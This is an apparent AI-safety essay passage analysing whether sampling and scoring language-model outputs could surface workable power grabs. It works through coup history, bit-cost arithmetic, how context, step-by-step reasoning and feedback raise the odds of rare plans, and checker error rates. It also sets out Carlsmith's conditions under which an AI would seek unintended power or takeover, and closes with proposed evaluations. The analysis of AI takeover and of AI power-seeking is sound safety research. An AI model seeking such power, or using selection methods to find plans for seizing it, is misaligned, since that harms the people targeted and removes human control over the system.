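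Much of a coup's success also depends on things the plotters could not write down beforehand. The same plan can succeed or fail depending on what a few hundred officers believe that morning. Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* argues that officers who see a coup under way find it hard to judge its chances and dangerous to pick the wrong side, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Coup-makers therefore have to convince the rest of the armed forces that they will win, according to Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*.

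The written record also overrepresents dramatic events. Scholars seldom study failed coups, according to a War on the Rocks review of Singh. If half of all attempts succeed but each success gets ten times as much text as each failure, 91% of the text about coups in a model's training data describes a success. Some reported coups never happened. Powell and Thyne checked 1,259 alleged coups against the historical record and dropped 809. They could find no evidence for 171, and another 167 involved no open attempt to take power and were mostly plots and rumours. The rest were mostly real events that did not fit their definition, such as rebel offensives. They exclude plots partly because governments can use invented plots to justify repression. The Cline Center has had to disown news stories about a study it never carried out, on American involvement in coups.

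A workable plan has to fit one situation, and its targets can read the same texts as the plotters. Kirkus Reviews' *Coup d'Etat by Edward Luttwak* points out that Luttwak's handbook lays down no rigid rules and constantly mentions circumstances that call for a different approach. The book also inspired precautions against coups around the world, so governments have prepared for well-known methods. In 1979, Luttwak wrote that he knew of only one proven case of plotters using his book (reprinted in the Ukrainian edition, *Державний переворот*, 2024). Their coup went very well at first, then failed with heavy loss of life.

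This evidence supports the claim that human text describes power grabs, and makes it plausible that some of them would work for the right people at the right moment. It gives no reason to think that a plan sampled for a particular company would work.

### How many bits a working plan costs

A billion samples provide about 30 bits of selection. Suppose a 200-token passage sets out a specific plan, and each token is on average one bit less likely than a token of ordinary text. The passage is then 200 bits less likely than an ordinary one of the same length. If the plan can be worded in about as many ways as there are ordinary passages, the chance that a single sample contains it in any wording is about $2^{-200}$, or one in $10^{60}$. A billion samples would reach the plan only if its tokens were on average at most about 0.15 bits less likely than ordinary ones, which adds up to 30 bits over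 200 tokens.

Assuming that every token adds extra improbability is harsh, though, because most words in an unusual plan are the ones any competent writer would use once the plan has taken its unusual turn. The extra improbability comes mainly from a few decisions. Suppose the plan departs from ordinary planning at ten points, and the model gives the unusual option a probability of one in eight each time. Each decision then adds three bits, for a total of 30 bits however long the text is.

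Missing facts can reduce a plan's probability as much as unusual decisions do. Suppose the blackmail plan works only if it gets five facts about the harbour board right, and the model has to guess each from 16 equally plausible possibilities. The guesses add 20 bits to the 20 already needed to select a one-in-a-million kind of plan.

| What the sample must contain | Cost in bits | Samples for an even chance |
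|---|---|---|
| Some blackmail plan | 20 | 700,000 |
| Ten unusual decisions at one in eight | 30 | 740 million |
| A blackmail plan with five guessed facts | 40 | 730 billion |
| 200 tokens, each one bit less likely | 200 | $10^{60}$ |

Drawing the right guesses is not enough, because the scorer must also distinguish them from the wrong ones. A simulator built from passenger numbers contains none of the board members' secrets, so it gives correct and incorrect guesses the same forecast. The company could draw 730 billion plans and still be unable to identify the one that would work. The same limit applies to anyone else who tries to get a plan that depends on specific secrets by sampling a model many times.

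### How context, reasoning and feedback lower the cost

These bit counts depend on what is in the model's prompt. If the company includes the board's correspondence in the request, and it contains the five facts, the model can copy them instead of guessing, which lowers the total from 40 bits to 20. If the correspondence also suggests that a rival has been paying a board member, the model may predict that the story will continue in that direction, and proposals involving pressure on the board could become 1,000 times more likely. The total is then about 10 bits, and 700 samples give an even chance of producing the plan at least once.

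Reasoning step by step can also make a strange plan more likely, because the plan may follow naturally from the thoughts before it. Suppose the model would reach blackmail through five intermediate thoughts, such as who allocates the berths and what those people want, and that each has a probability of one half given the one before. If the model then proposes blackmail one time in eight, the whole path has a probability of 1 in 256, or eight bits. About 180 samples give an even chance of drawing a plan that would take 700,000 samples if the model answered at once. The rate measured without reasoning is therefore not an upper bound on the rate with reasoning. Reasoning may also make power grabs rarer, if the model thinks about lawful alternatives or about what happens when a board member goes to the police.

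Feedback reduces the number of tries most. If something can check each of the ten unusual decisions as soon as the model makes it, the model needs about eight tries per decision, or 80 in total, compared with about a billion when sampling whole plans. Staged search gives the same saving when the score rises along the way. A developer can easily get such feedback from a simulator, but a simulator includes only what its builders put in. To get feedback from the harbour board, the company has to approach the board, and a failed approach warns it, so later tries are less likely to succeed than the first. Feedback is therefore easiest to get for plans that do not rely on surprise.

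### Can a predictor know more than its authors?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can demand more ability than its writers had. For example, someone can multiply two large primes and write down the product, followed by the two factors. Predicting the factors from the product alone requires factoring the number, which is far harder than multiplying. Similarly, a scientist can copy an experimental result from a notebook, but a model predicting that text has to work out what the experiment would show. Nothing in the training objective stops a model's ability at the human level, so a model trained on human text need not be limited to its writers' skill at seizing power.

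The argument also applies to records of coups. A historian describes what the plotters intended and then reports how the coup ended. To predict the ending well from this description, a model must judge whether the plan was good, which the plotters often failed to do. Training on such histories could therefore make a model better at scoring plans, even if none of the plans in them was clever.

One reply is that training rewards this ability but may not produce it. A model that cannot factor a number spreads its probability over many plausible digits, which gives it a higher loss. It can likewise spread its probability over the possible outcomes of a coup. Human text is also a distorted record, because it overrepresents successes and omits things that affected the outcomes.

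A second reply is that the model's samples may be no better than the plans of the people who wrote its training text. An accurate predictor that continues the diary of an incompetent plotter writes an incompetent plan, even if it could predict that the plan will fail. But if a company uses the same model to score the samples, the selection draws on whatever judgement the model has gained. Yudkowsky's argument therefore weakly supports the claim that a model's ordinary samples contain workable power grabs, and more strongly supports the claim that a scorer could recognise one.

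### Asking an oracle for 100 plans

Another argument is that powerful plans tend to be dangerous whoever writes them. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a LessWrong post by Raemon, paraphrases a conversation with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. Wentworth imagines a user asking an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, for 100 plans to cure cancer. The space of plans is exponentially large and most plans in it do not work, though he thinks many people would expect about half of the 100 to be reasonable. In his view, most plans that do work rely on something that pursues goals and gathers power, and most ways of gathering power are hostile to human values. Finding a good plan is therefore difficult even if the AI takes no action itself. A person checking the plans by hand would have to read a great many to reach a good one, and might not recognise the bad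 ones.

Richard Ngo replied that the same argument would apply to beating a grandmaster at chess or proving the Riemann hypothesis, and that it clearly fails for chess. He conceded for the sake of argument that it holds for taking over the galaxy, but asked why curing cancer should also count as dangerous. He hoped that the first systems able to do groundbreaking science would be much better at science than at taking over the world. Others in the thread suggested that a task's danger depends on how hard it is and how entangled it is with the rest of the world. By that standard, a ferry monopoly is closer to founding a large company, which they thought dangerous, than to chess.

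Another commenter pointed out that "most plans" is undefined without a way to weight them, and that the answer depends on how the system can act. If it can only propose a chemical mixture to inject into a patient, a mixture of tiny robots that first seize power is far more complicated than a drug. If it can only upload a program to a server, it needs to gain some influence before it can treat anyone, so a power grab is a much smaller step. Pope challenged Bensinger's random plans on this point. With a human-like prior, 100 plans to cure cancer would mostly resemble grant proposals. If power grabs have a probability of one in a million, the chance that the 100 plans include one is 0.01%. Wentworth's argument applies to such a prior only after heavy selection for a goal that ordinary plans rarely achieve.

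Nate Soares of MIRI argued that the world is too large and chaotic for any plan to cover every eventuality, because most of the plan's branches would deal with things that never happen. A plan can stay short only if it includes something that reasons as events unfold. An oracle asked for something hard can therefore fail to find a plan, run out of memory or time, propose running a reasoner, or ask for observations and give one step at a time. In the last two cases, safety depends on the reasoner or the oracle itself. Soares allowed that curing cancer might not require such a reasoner if enough rapid trial and error would work.

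Participants in the thread tested this on chess by asking whether an oracle could write a book that would let a beginner beat Magnus Carlsen, then the world's best player. One participant suggested preparing lines in which Carlsen's replies are almost forced. Another multiplied the frequencies of the usual replies in one well-known opening and found that the game would still be following the book after six moves about 20% of the time. Even a 40-move line in which each reply is 98% predictable would be followed to the end only 45% of the time. The participant who had suggested forced lines gave up the idea.

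These odds are a serious problem for any power grab written in advance. If the blackmail plan has 20 steps and people react as expected to each one 90% of the time, the whole sequence goes as written 12% of the time. A short plan might work if it hands the job to a capable agent, either a person or another AI, and lets that agent adapt. Human text contains many such plans, and selecting one takes few bits. Whether the plan succeeds depends almost entirely on the agent.

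### Could a checker find the rare good plans?

The rest of the thread is about claim 4, applied to good plans. One commenter doubted that it matters whether one plan in 100 is good or one in ten billion, because that is only the difference between 7 bits and 33. The commenter argued that people could train a model to imitate human judgements of plans, then use it to train the planner. The commenter's own guess was that finding good plans takes between 1,000 and 100,000 bits, which they expected better techniques to supply eventually.

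A critic objected that judging plans would take too long. If a person needs ten hours to assess one plan and one plan in $10^8$ is good, finding a good one takes about 100,000 years. If one in $10^{10}$ is good, it takes about 11 million years. The first commenter replied that people need not wait for a success, since they can compare two bad plans or mark the part of a plan that went wrong, as researchers did when they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The critic agreed that this helps but doubted it would be enough. People can easily tell whether a car has crashed or a program has broken into a computer, yet it has been hard to build systems that pass these tests. By October 2026 AI systems had become much better at hacking, which weakens that example, but success at hacking can be checked quickly and exactly.

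Errors in the check may matter more than the effort of checking. Another participant supposed that there are $10^{50}$ harmful plans for each good one and that the checker wrongly passes one harmful plan in a million. Then $10^{44}$ harmful plans would pass for each good one. The first commenter thought that repeated checks could reduce the error rate, but the participant answered that the checks would have the same blind spots.

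The same arithmetic makes workable power grabs hard to find on purpose. If one power grab in a million would work, and the scorer wrongly approves one unworkable plan in 1,000, only about one approved plan in 1,000 works. Checking again with the same simulator does not help if its mistakes come from something it does not model, such as which board members would go to the police.

### When would a power grab be worth trying?

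A plan can be workable and still be a poor choice. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, sets out in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* what has to be true before an AI would rationally seek power that nobody meant it to have. He groups the conditions under three headings:

- **Agency.** The AI can make plans and choose between them, its behaviour really follows from that planning, it sticks to the plan it chose, and its search includes plans for seizing power.
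- **Motivation.** The AI cares at least partly about results in the world, over a long enough period to gain power and use it.
- **Incentives.** The best plan for seizing power looks better to the AI overall than the best plan that does not involve it.

He thinks developers will probably build AIs that meet the first two sets of conditions, since a useful assistant or employee meets most of them too. He is less sure about incentives. These depend on the chance of success $P$, the value $A$ of the power gained, the AI's dislike $I$ of what it must do to get there, its dislike $F$ of trying and failing, and its satisfaction $S$ with the best alternative. Written as a simple expected value, the power grab wins if

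$$P\,(A-I) - (1-P)\,F \;>\; S$$

Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her firm's payment system and has even odds of getting away with $10 million, after which she would have to live on the run. Suppose $A$ is 10, $I$ is 4, $F$ is 8 and $S$ is 2, in arbitrary units. At even odds, the theft is worth −1 to her, so she stays honest. The theft is the better choice only if its chance of success exceeds 71%. A better job, a stronger conscience or a harsher penalty raises this threshold.

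According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for AI takeover avoids these trade-offs by assuming an AI that could take over very easily and in many ways. Failure is then so unlikely that $F$ hardly matters, and the AI can choose a route that its inhibitions do not cover, so almost any benefit from holding power is enough to favor a takeover. He finds it disturbingly plausible that a superintelligent AI could be in this position if AI develops very fast, but thinks other capable AIs may prevent it. He is more worried about a broader condition in which people keep control only because AIs choose not to take it or people successfully restrict what AIs can do.

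A system that samples and scores plans can meet many of these conditions even if its language model has no goals. The ferry company's planner considers a power grab whenever it draws one. Its five-year passenger forecast supplies both the concern with results and the time horizon. Anything the scorer leaves out, including the harm to the board members and perhaps the penalty for getting caught, adds nothing to $I$ or $F$. Carlsmith's list is therefore more useful here as a description of the scorer than of the model. The company can raise $F$ by making the simulator count the prison sentence.

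One can object that his analysis assumes an AI with a roughly accurate view of its chances, but selection tends to produce overrated plans. Suppose a power grab has a 30% chance of success and the scorer puts it at 80%. With the numbers above, the company goes ahead when a correct estimate would have stopped it. Half of the plotters in Powell and Thyne's record failed, presumably after judging their chances good enough. A poor scorer can therefore lead to a failed power grab where an accurate one would have led to a new timetable.

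### What evidence would decide it

Researchers can settle whether human text describes power grabs by searching training data, which some developers publish. They can also measure how often a model produces such plans by combining the sampling methods for rare outputs with a judge trained to recognise power grabs. These tests should vary the context and let the model reason, since either can change the probability of such a plan by a large factor. A low rate on short requests without background documents would be weak reassurance.

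Carrying out the plans to see whether they work would be irresponsible, but games allow a partial test. In Diplomacy, or in a simulated organisation with human players, researchers could measure how often sampled takeover plans and lawful plans succeed under the same rules. If takeover plans won no more often as $n$ grew, that would be evidence that the scorer could not pick out the workable ones or that the samples contained too few. Success in a game would be weaker evidence, because the game's designers decide how the other players can respond.

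A cleaner test of whether a scorer can recognise a workable plan would be to ask it to predict the outcomes of coups that began after its training data ended, using only what was known on the first day. Powell and Thyne still update their list of coups, and their data page added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026, with the outcome to follow within a week. About half of all attempts succeed, so a scorer without skill would be right about half the time, and it would take roughly 50 cases to distinguish that from 70% accuracy with much confidence. There were only 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010, and at that rate it would take 22 years to collect 50. There are already enough older coups, but the model has probably read how they ended. Researchers could remove the names and dates, though a model that knows the period well might still recognise the case.
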